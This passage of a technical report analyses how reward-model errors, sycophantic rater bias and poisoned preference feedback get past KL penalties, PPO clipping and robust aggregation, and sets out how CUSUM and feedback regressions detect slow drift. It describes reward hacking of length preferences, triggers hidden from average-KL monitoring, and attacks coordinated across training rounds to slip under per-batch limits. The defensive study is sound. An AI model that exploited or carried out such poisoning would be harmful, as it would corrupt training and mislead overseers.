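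| The same, adjusted for answer length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |

Much of the gain from RLOO disappears after the adjustment for length, so the policy had probably exploited the judge's preference for long answers. CFPO exploited this preference less and preserved more of the model's earlier ability. Its reward rose more slowly in the reasoning experiments, so part of the benefit here may come from changing the policy less. A smaller learning rate or a shorter run might have had a similar effect. None of the three methods was designed for poisoned feedback, and these results measure accuracy and stability, not resistance to an attacker.

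### The KL penalty when reward errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty always measures distance from the reference policy, whereas a trust region moves with the policy being trained. In principle, the penalty should therefore keep a mistaken reward from moving the model too far from the reference, but whether it does depends on how extreme the reward errors can be.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the recorded reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The error has a light tail if the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as with a normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than exponentially, for example in proportion to $1/t^3$.

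The following calculation shows why this matters. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that an answer from the reference policy has an error above $t$. Now consider a policy that gives such an answer with probability $a$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average recorded reward rises by about $at$, and its KL divergence is at most about $a \ln(1/p(t))$. The gain for each unit of divergence is therefore at least roughly

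$$\frac{t}{\ln(1/p(t))}$$

With an exponential tail, $p(t) = e^{-t}$ and the ratio is 1 for every $t$, so larger errors are no more attractive than smaller ones. With a normal distribution, the ratio shrinks as $t$ grows. With $p(t) = 1/t^3$, it is $t/(3 \ln t)$, which grows without limit.

Suppose the reference policy's answers are overrated by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. It then produces an answer overrated by more than a million once in $10^{18}$ answers. A policy that gives such an answer once in 1,000 raises its average reward by about 1,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.03. The other 999 answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. Ordinary values of $\beta$ are far too small to prevent this. In the exact solution from the start of the report, $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. This average is infinite when the error is heavy-tailed, so no best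 policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality. They also measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with this light-tailed case, so heavy-tailed errors are more a concern for future reward models than for current ones. A developer can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, which limits how large the error can be.

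A light tail doesn't protect against ordinary bias. In the earlier sycophancy example, a small, constant bonus raised the agreement rate from 10% to 46%. Such a bonus also depends on a feature of the answer that can vary with quality, so the proof's independence assumption may not hold. Capping the reward gives little practical protection. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution can still multiply the odds between two answers by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

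A developer who monitors only the average KL divergence can also miss a large change on rare prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the model goes from obeying it once in 1,000 attempts to always obeying it, the divergence on those prompts is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, but the average over all prompts is less than 0.007. The KL penalty still counts the full 6.9 against the reward on each triggered prompt.

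### False positives and false negatives in checked rewards

Most experiments on wrong rewards in reinforcement learning use tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches an answer key or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This setup, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, involves no human preferences, but it usually uses PPO's clip or GRPO's version of it.

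Such a checker can make two kinds of mistake. Let $\rho^+$ be its false positive rate, the chance of rewarding a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ its false negative rate, the chance of rejecting a correct one. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the recorded reward averages

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

so the difference between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If both rates equal $e$, this is the familiar $1 - 2e$ from random label flips.

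In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the sign of this factor decides what GRPO learns. If it is positive, correct answers become more common, though more slowly. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted. They also calculated that PPO's clipping doesn't affect the main direction of change when steps are small, so it can slow a model that is learning from a misleading reward but not reverse what it learns.

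El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, recover the true reward on average by replacing each recorded reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction changes a recorded reward of 1 to 1.29 and a recorded 0 to −0.14. A correct answer then averages 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14), and a wrong one averages 0. rDPO uses the same idea. The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which cancels any rescaling of the rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also correct the divisor, or use a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide.

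They tested whether clipping could replace the correction, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, school mathematics problems and 50 training steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| False positives, false negatives | No clipping | PPO clipping | Tighter clipping | PPO clipping and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| 20%, 30% | 47.0 | 53.8 | 43.6 | 58.8 |
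| 30%, 40% | 41.8 | 48.5 | 34.4 | 56.2 |

Clipping raised accuracy by about 6 or 7 percentage points at every error rate, but accuracy still fell as errors became more common. Tighter clipping lowered accuracy, presumably because it kept the model from learning enough in 50 steps.

The correction may help by enlarging the updates rather than by removing errors. In Dr. GRPO, if the two error rates are the same for every problem, subtracting the group average cancels the $\rho^+$ in the numerator, so the correction only divides every advantage by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty by that factor. This could also explain an odd result from the paper's longer runs, in which the Llama model scored 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards (10% false positives and 20% false negatives) but only 65.7% with perfect ones.

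In tests with real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct code, then counting how often the reward model detected the errors. A language model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, so the actual false positive rates could be higher.

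Rad and colleagues predict that errors only slow training, which needs about twice as many steps when the factor is 0.5, while El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors lower the final accuracy. The results differ because of the KL penalty. With a fixed penalty, a weaker reward signal leaves the trained policy closer to the reference policy, whereas without one, training can continue until wrong answers disappear.

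Both results assume that the checker makes its mistakes independently each time. A wrong answer key violates this assumption because the checker rejects every correct answer to that problem and rewards every answer that matches the key. The false negative rate for that problem is 100%, so the factor can't be positive, even if it averages 0.8 over the whole dataset. The model learns either nothing or the wrong answer from that problem.

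### Whether clipping lets models learn from wrong rewards

Several studies in 2025 suggested that wrong rewards hardly matter. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Math models on random rewards, giving each answer a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, and reported large gains on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

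Shao and colleagues attributed these gains to clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears at 0.60 if the token started at 0.50, and at 0.012 if it started at 0.01. Random rewards should push tokens up and down equally, but the clip allows larger increases for tokens that are already likely. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If the model is already good at mathematics, that might be solving the problem correctly.

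Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in December 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times, with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping, so clipping can't be what causes the gains. Accuracy could also decline when clipping was used. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Chen and colleagues calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because random changes to the model cancel out over many steps, while small consistent ones add up.

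Clipping made the model's answers less varied. Without it, the answers became more varied and training could become unstable. A distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150, when its gradients became extremely large. This fits the view that clipping guards against destructive steps rather than providing information about which answers are right.

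The cause of the gains remains unclear. Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are correct. Their formulas explain why stronger models fluctuate less but not why they improve, because the formulas also imply that random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little on harder problems. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

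Shao and colleagues had made a related claim about wrong answer keys, reporting that a model trained only on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one, and some answers differed from the key only in how they were written.

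Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists by program and by language model, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. After training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on these, they compared it with the same model trained on correct answers:

| Test | Accuracy lost by training on wrong answers |
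|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 9.0% |
| AIME competition problems | 10.0% |
| AMC competition problems | 8.5% |

The model did no better than one trained with a reward only for putting its final answer in a box, so most of its gain from the wrong answers probably came from learning the expected answer format. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less damage, with a loss of about 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong.

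Zhu and Kang also tested five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, with half of the answers wrong. Two of them, DAPO and SAPO, change the clipping rule. Another corrects rewards for known error rates, and they gave it the true rates. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with correct answers. One would expect this if the errors are tied to particular problems, since neither changing the clipping rule nor knowing the average error rate can identify those problems.

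The wrong answers in this experiment came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model could easily produce them again. When it trained on them, its rewards were 149% higher on average than when it trained on correct answers, and its answers became less varied. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

Naturally occurring mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original tasks than on the corrected ones. The reward correction again gave no consistent improvement.

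This settles the claim about wrong answer keys fairly well, at least for the model and dataset it was based on, but not the claim about coin-flip rewards. Zhu and Kang tested "random annotations", which left the model worse than before training, but these were random numbers used as answer keys. Such a key rewards only the rare answer that matches by accident, whereas a coin flip rewards half of all answers, correct or not.

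These results can't be used to estimate how large the losses would be with human feedback. A mathematics problem has a correct answer that the model may already be able to find, while many preference pairs have no correct answer, and raters give graded and conflicting judgements. Zhu and Kang leave open whether their results hold for open-ended tasks. The correction for false positives and negatives is also hard to use with human feedback, because it requires examples for which the developer knows the right answer.

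Clipping works the same way with human feedback as with automatically checked answers, because PPO's objective contains only the advantage and the probability ratio, wherever the reward came from. The distinction between random and consistent errors also still applies. A rater's misclicks are like a checker's random errors, which mostly slow training down. If raters consistently prefer a flattering answer to the same question, their preference acts like a wrong answer key, and no clip setting will make the policy prefer the answer they reject.

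## Why a small, consistent bias gets past limits on each batch

Clipping and trust regions limit how far one batch can move the model, but they apply to each batch separately. A bias small enough to stay within the limit can still change the model a great deal over many batches if it always pushes in the same direction.

### How random errors and a constant bias add up

Suppose that each update changes some behaviour, such as how often the assistant agrees with mistaken users, by a random error of typical size $s$. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and after $T$ updates their total has a typical size of $s\sqrt{T}$. A constant bias $b$ in every update never cancels, so its total is $bT$. The two totals are equal when

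$$bT = s\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T = \left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2$$

If the bias is a tenth of the size of the random errors, it catches up after 100 updates:

| Updates | Total of random errors ($s = 1$) | Total of constant bias ($b = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 |

With one update a week, 100 updates take almost two years. With the cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours that Behdin and colleagues report for Cursor Tab, they take about a week.

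Making every update half as large doesn't change this comparison. Both totals halve, and the bias still catches up after 100 updates.

The bound from per-example gradient clipping also adds up from week to week. In the running example, 100 hostile comparisons a week controlled the equivalent of at most two training steps out of 100. Over a year, that comes to at most 104 steps, slightly more than a whole week of training, and the attacker can use them all to push the model in the same direction.

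The bias grows linearly only if nothing reverses earlier changes to the model. If each update also undid 1% of the accumulated change, the bias in the table would level off at 10 and the random errors at about 7. Honest labels that contradict the bias can have this effect, and so can a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference policy. But if most raters share the bias, too few honest labels contradict it.

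A theoretical result by Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, has a similar form. They consider a learner that collects $K$ comparisons one at a time while an attacker flips at most $C$ of the labels, and they bound the total reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy. For a learner that cares about average outcomes, the bound grows roughly in proportion to

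$$\sqrt{K} + C$$

If $C$ is fixed, the loss per comparison shrinks towards zero. If the attacker flips 1% of all labels, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$ and overtakes $\sqrt{K}$ after about 10,000 comparisons. This upper limit on the loss applies to simple linear rewards, and an actual attack may do less damage.

### Repeated growth under PPO's clip

The updated policy writes the answers for the next batch, so PPO's usual limit of 1.2 times a token's earlier probability then starts from a higher value. In an idealised case, every batch rewards the same token and training takes its probability exactly to the limit. A probability of 0.10 then grows to

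$$0.10 \times 1.2^{12} \approx 0.89$$

after twelve batches. Halving the clip range, so that the factor is 1.1, only delays this to 23 batches. A limit of 0.15 on the total variation in each batch would allow it in six.

The same factor of 1.2 would raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.91 in 50 batches, or half a week in the running example. A real run would probably take much longer, because at the starting probability most batches of 100 answers wouldn't contain the token.

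### Fixed and replaced reference policies

In the earlier sycophancy example, the raters' mild preference gave agreeing answers a bonus of 0.405. Suppose the developer uses a strong KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 2. The exact solution for one round multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.405/2}$, or 1.22, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 10% to about 12%.

If the original model remains the reference and the bonus stays the same, every later round has the same optimum and the habit stays near 12%. If each round instead starts from the last model and uses it as the reference, the odds grow by a factor of 1.22 each time. After ten rounds, the odds are 7.6 times higher and the habit is at about 46%. One round with $\beta$ at 0.2 would give the same result, so replacing the reference over ten rounds makes the penalty ten times weaker.

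A developer who measures only the KL divergence between consecutive rounds would see little of this. On these prompts, no round moves the policy by more than about 0.005, and the ten divergences add up to 0.04. The divergence between the final model and the original is 0.42, because small steps in the same direction produce a much larger overall divergence than the sum of their separate divergences.

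A developer can also choose a reference between the original model and the latest one. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a "soft update", which merges part of the new model into the old reference. The following table compares the options, assuming that averaging two models' weights also averages their log-odds, as it does for log-linear policies:

| Reference policy | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
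|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original model | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| An even mix of the original and the last round's model | 12% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Moves halfway to the new model after each round | 12% | 17% | 25% | 48% |
| The last round's model | 12% | 23% | 46% | 86% |

A soft update only slows the growth, because the original model's share in the reference keeps shrinking. Giving the original model a permanent share stops the growth, as long as the bonus stays the same.

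A fixed reference also holds back wanted changes. Suppose 88% of raters prefer a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which corresponds to a score gap of 2, and the original model asks one 10% of the time. With $\beta$ at 2 and a fixed reference, the rate rises to 23% and stays there. If the reference is replaced each round, the rate is above 99% after ten rounds. The developer could instead keep the reference fixed and weaken the penalty by lowering $\beta$ to about 0.45. The model would then ask a clarifying question 90% of the time, but it would also agree with mistaken users 21% of the time.

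Researchers have often treated this drawback as a reason to change the reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that a fixed reference can limit performance, since the penalty keeps the policy close to the model that training should improve. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which a changing reference gave better results than a fixed one. Such comparisons usually measure overall quality, so they might not detect a small bias growing at the same time.

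Replacing the reference can also reduce the effect of random errors. After $T$ rounds, the real differences in quality have grown by a factor of $T$, while independent errors have grown only by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. With a fixed reference, all the random error in the latest scores carries over to the policy.

*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021), which studies reinforcement learning with KL penalties, notes that errors cancel over many rounds only in specific circumstances, such as when earlier errors don't predict later ones. *StaQ* (2025) says that earlier errors may often predict later ones in practice, because each round reuses the previous network and much of the same data. In its own tests on simple control problems, though, the average error was still smaller than the latest one. A bias that raters share is entirely predictable from one round to the next, so averaging doesn't reduce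 it.

### Attacks spread over many rounds

Research on distributed training shows how an attacker can exploit the difference between random and consistent errors. In this setup, many computers, called workers, calculate gradients on their own data, and a central server combines them into one update. Because some workers may be malicious, the server can replace the plain average with a median or a similar rule that limits the effect of unusual gradients.

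Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that such rules fail against attacks coordinated across rounds. ("Byzantine" workers are those that may send anything.) The attackers keep their gradients within the normal variation among honest workers, so they don't stand out in any round, but their small deviations all point the same way and accumulate.

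The researchers proved that this problem affects every method whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the workers' identities in each round. With enough workers, there is always a training problem on which such a method ends with a loss above the minimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of malicious workers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. More rounds of training don't remove this error. A defence therefore has to keep track of what each worker sent in earlier rounds.

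The defence that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts, momentum and centered clipping. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients $g_t$ instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = (1-\gamma)\,g_t + \gamma\,m_{t-1}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the running average shrinks independent noise to about 7% of its original size but leaves a constant bias at full size. A bias a tenth as large as the noise is almost undetectable in a single gradient, but in the running average it is larger than the remaining noise.

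Centered clipping then limits each worker's distance from the previous round's combined update $v$, instead of limiting the length of what the worker sends:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\; \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose 20 honest workers send the same vector of length 1, and 5 attackers send its exact opposite. Ordinary clipping at a length of 1 changes nothing, so the average has a length of 0.6. If $v$ equals the honest vector and $\tau$ is 0.2, centered clipping gives a vector of length 0.96.

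To test the defence, the researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Of the 25 workers, 5 were malicious in three of the attacks and 11 in the fourth. Without momentum, every robust rule they tested, including centered clipping, lost much accuracy to an attack spread over time. With momentum, centered clipping performed best in almost every experiment and came very close to training without attackers.

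In another experiment, this time without attackers, the researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. With median-based rules, the classifier reached only 75% accuracy. It learned just the two most common digits because the rules treated the gradients from all the others as outliers. Centered clipping avoided this. A developer who used a median to combine feedback from raters could lose the feedback on rare subjects in the same way.

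Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues later found weaknesses in centered clipping that let attackers get around it (*Byzantines can also Learn from History*, 2022).

A developer could try a similar defence for raters by keeping a running average of the gradients from each account's comparisons, but there are several difficulties:

- The malicious accounts have to stay the same. If different workers can be malicious in each round, the proof of failure applies to every method, so an attacker who keeps opening new accounts could defeat the defence.
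- The theory assumes that honest workers' gradients agree on average. A rater with an honest minority view differs from the others consistently, and momentum would make that difference stand out as clearly as an attack.
- If most raters share a bias, it becomes part of $v$, and the clipping then acts against the raters who don't share it.
- Storage could be expensive. For a model with 7 billion parameters, running averages for 100 raters would take about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per number.

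### Slow preparation for sudden damage

An attacker can also use many updates to prepare a model for damage that happens in a single update. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on clean data for 20,000 updates. For the next 1,000 updates, the simulated attacker kept the test accuracy within a normal range while making the model extremely sensitive to one future batch, which contained only unaltered data.

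A single update on that batch cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%, even though the researchers clipped gradients to a length of 10. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch cut accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%. A developer who stopped training whenever accuracy fell would have had no warning before the final update.

Tighter clipping prevented much of the damage:

| Limit on gradient length | Accuracy after the final update |
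|---|---|
| None | 21.73% |
| 10 | 27.66% |
| 1 | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 80.98% |

Clipping also slowed ordinary training, so a developer who tightens the limit gives up some training speed. Still, the result shows that limiting each update can weaken an attack that builds up over time, if the limit is tight enough for the number of updates the attacker can influence.

The attacker in this test had far more power than a rater because it altered the gradients directly, as a malicious worker could in distributed training. When Pang and colleagues allowed only small changes to the training images, the final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points. In both cases, the attacker knew the model's current weights and the contents of the future batch.

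Karimireddy et al. and Pang et al. both used supervised image classifiers, which learn from a correct label for every image, so applying their results to preference tuning is an inference. Small errors should still add up, since that arithmetic doesn't depend on the task. But the size of the effect may differ, because a language model also writes the answers that people judge in the next round, and a KL penalty may limit the effect.

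### Tests in repeated preference training

No published experiment seems to have added the same small bias in every round and compared a fixed reference with a replaced one, and the closest ran for only three or four rounds. The review of earlier work in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites at least eight studies of poisoning in offline preference training but only one of attacks on online training.

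The three-round DPO experiment by Fu and Xue, in which each round's model became the next round's reference, also included other rates of random label flips. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against the model before preference training, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge:

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with a merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
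| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

When half of the labels were flipped, the errors had no overall direction, and quality barely changed. At the highest flip rate, 70%, most labels pointed the wrong way, and the model got worse every round, falling 0.8, then 3.3, then 7.2 points below an even result. This fits the prediction that consistent errors build up and directionless ones mostly don't, although flipping most of the labels is a much cruder test than introducing a small bias.

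The results at 10% and 30% are harder to explain, because quality fell in the third round even though most labels were still right. Overtraining on the same prompts can't be the whole reason, because the model kept improving when no labels were flipped. But the test had only about 1,000 prompts, so chance alone could produce a difference of around two points.

Fu and Xue's own method, the merged reference, combines the models from all rounds so far, including the original. With 70% of labels flipped, it slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The method sets each model's share by how well the combination fits the preference data, so a consistent bias in the data could increase the share of the most biased model.

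In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied which model each round should start from. They ran four rounds of PPO on a model with 410 million parameters. A larger reward model replaced the raters, with no errors added deliberately, so the errors came from the small reward models used for training.

Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last model, the policy overfitted its reward model in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the simulated raters didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, partly because its less varied answers gave it less to learn from. Starting from a mix of earlier models led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overfitted most did not recover. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting also limits how much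 the model can gain from further training.

This supports returning to the original model, but it is weaker evidence about which reference policy to use. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so the starting point probably mattered much more than the reference.

Wolf and colleagues also found that overfitting became less severe over the rounds, especially when they trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. New comparisons could correct the reward model because the simulated raters accurately judged the answers it had overrated. Raters who share a bias would repeat the mistake.

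Answer length shows how a shared bias can grow over several rounds of preference training. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, replacing the reference model each time and using a reward model to judge the answers. The first round made the average answer about 1.5 times as long. By the third round, answers were about four times their original length and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. One would expect length to grow by a similar factor each round if every round starts from the last model and rewards length again.

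When the researchers added a length penalty from the second round onward, the average length stayed close to its first-round level. *AIPO* (2024) also reports that repeated preference training improved performance but made models exploit length more. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that several iterative methods were producing answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while their length-adjusted win rates stopped improving. Its own method reduces the weight of any part of the reward that starts to dominate, and kept answers at about 1,600 tokens.

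These studies of length didn't include a comparison run with the same training and a fixed reference. Some of the growth in length may therefore come from more training on a reward that favours long answers, which would also lengthen answers in a single extended run. Liu and colleagues found that extra passes over the first round's data didn't significantly improve quality, but a fair test would collect new comparisons each round and vary only whether the reference is updated.

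## Detecting a slow bias across updates

Limits on each update don't stop a small, consistent bias, so a developer also needs a way to notice one before it grows large. The bias starts in the incoming feedback and builds up in the trained model, and it can show up in both.

### Comparing each version with the original model

In the running example, the developer tests every version of the assistant on a probe set of 500 fixed prompts. Suppose each prompt contains a false claim, and the developer records how often the assistant agrees with it. The original model agrees 10% of the time, and training raises the rate by half a percentage point a week.

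A share $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 1.3 points here. A comparison of two versions contains the chance errors of both, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

| Week | Agreement with false claims | Rise since last week, in standard errors | Rise since the original model, in standard errors |
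|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 17.5% | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Comparing each version with last week's is almost useless. A test that raises an alarm in 5% of weeks when nothing has changed would raise one in only about 8% of these weeks. Comparing with the original model works better, because the rise reaches 7.5 points after 15 weeks and the standard error hardly grows.

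Using the same prompts every week reduces the chance error, because most prompts get the same kind of answer from both versions. If independent answers would differ on 18% of prompts but only 6% change, the standard error of a weekly comparison falls from 1.9 to 1.1 points. The weekly rise is still less than half this reduced standard error.

The developer reuses the original model's result in every later comparison, so an error in it never averages out. Measuring the original model many times is therefore worthwhile. If the original model's rate were known exactly, the rise at week 15 would be 4.4 standard errors instead of 3.5. The developer should also keep the original model's answers. If a language model judges whether an answer agrees with the claim, replacing that judge could shift the measured rate, and the developer would have to judge the old answers again with the new one.

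### CUSUM

A developer can detect a small change sooner by adding up evidence from every week instead of testing each week alone. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does this with a running total. Let $x_t$ be the rate measured in week $t$, $\mu_0$ the original rate and $s$ the standard error of one week's measurement. In the form given by Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, the total is

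$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{s} - k\right)$$

and the developer raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is the deviation that the developer tolerates in any one week. With $k$ at 0.5 and $s$ at 1.3 points, a week at 10.7% leaves the total unchanged, a week at 12% adds about 1, and an ordinary week at 10% subtracts 0.5. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later rise.

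Without an allowance, the total would have no tendency to fall and would eventually cross the threshold by chance. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a signal-processing paper, sets the allowance midway between the averages before and after the change. By that rule, an allowance of 0.5 suits a rise of one standard error, or 1.3 points.

Two averages describe how well such an alarm works, as Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, explain: the time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the delay before a real change triggers one. For normally distributed errors, a standard approximation gives both. If the rate has risen by $\delta$ standard errors, then with $\Delta = \delta - k$ and $b = h + 1.166$, the average number of weeks until an alarm is about

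$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}$$

A lasting rise of one percentage point is 0.745 standard errors. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the formula gives an average wait of 17 weeks before the alarm. The usual alternative is a three-sigma alarm, which goes off when a single week's rate is more than three standard errors above the baseline, or above 14% here. A model at 11% has a 1.2% chance of exceeding that in any one week, so the average wait is 83 weeks.

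| Lasting rise | Average weeks until a CUSUM alarm | Average weeks until a three-sigma alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 940 | 740 |
| 0.5 points | 69 | 230 |
| 1 point | 17 | 83 |
| 2 points | 6 | 15 |
| 4 points | 2 to 3 | 2 |

CUSUM detects small lasting changes much faster, even though it gives slightly fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 4 would cut the delay for a one-point rise to 13 weeks, but a false alarm would occur about every six and a half years instead of every 18. Matching the allowance exactly to a one-point rise would save less than a week.

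CUSUM has less of an advantage when the bias keeps growing. If agreement rises by half a point every week and the developer knows the original rate precisely, CUSUM would go off after about six weeks and the three-sigma alarm after about seven. Most of the benefit then comes from comparing each week with a fixed baseline.

A mistaken baseline is also a bigger problem with CUSUM. Suppose the developer measured the original model once and got a result one standard error too low. Every later weekly result would then look one standard error too high, and CUSUM would give a false alarm after about ten weeks.

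Some uses of CUSUM deliberately move the baseline. *Real Time Sentiment Change Detection of Twitter Data Streams* (Tasoulis, Vrahatis and colleagues, 2018) restarts the total after each alarm and uses the average of the latest posts as the new baseline. That makes sense for tracking public opinion, which can change several times. A developer who did the same would accept the existing drift as normal and check only for further drift.

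### Weekly regressions on the feedback

The feedback can reveal a bias before the model has changed much. Each week, the developer can fit a logistic regression that predicts the preferred answer from the differences between the two answers:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(w_0 + w_{\text{length}}\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{agree}}\,\Delta_{\text{agree}} + \dots\big)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{agree}}$ is 1 if only the first answer agrees with the user, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The constant $w_0$ captures any tendency to choose the first answer. Including length matters because agreeing answers may differ in length from corrections, and raters could be responding to length rather than agreement.

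The coefficient $w_{\text{agree}}$ estimates the bonus that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn for agreement. In the earlier sycophancy example, raters chose the agreeing answer in 60% of 1,000 mixed pairs, where one answer agreed and the other didn't. This gives a coefficient of 0.405 with a standard error of about 0.065, so one week of data would be enough to detect it.

A slow drift needs a much weaker bias. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and each week's model becomes the next week's reference. Agreement then rises from 10% to 10.5% in a week if raters choose the agreeing answer 52.7% of the time, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.109. This coefficient is 1.7 standard errors from zero with one week's feedback and 3.4 with four weeks' feedback. The developer could therefore find the bias in about a month, by which time agreement on the probe set would have risen only to about 12%.

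This estimate assumes that each label is independent evidence, which may be far from true. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often share an employer, a region and a schedule. For groups of $n$ raters whose judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the number of labels is effectively divided by

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

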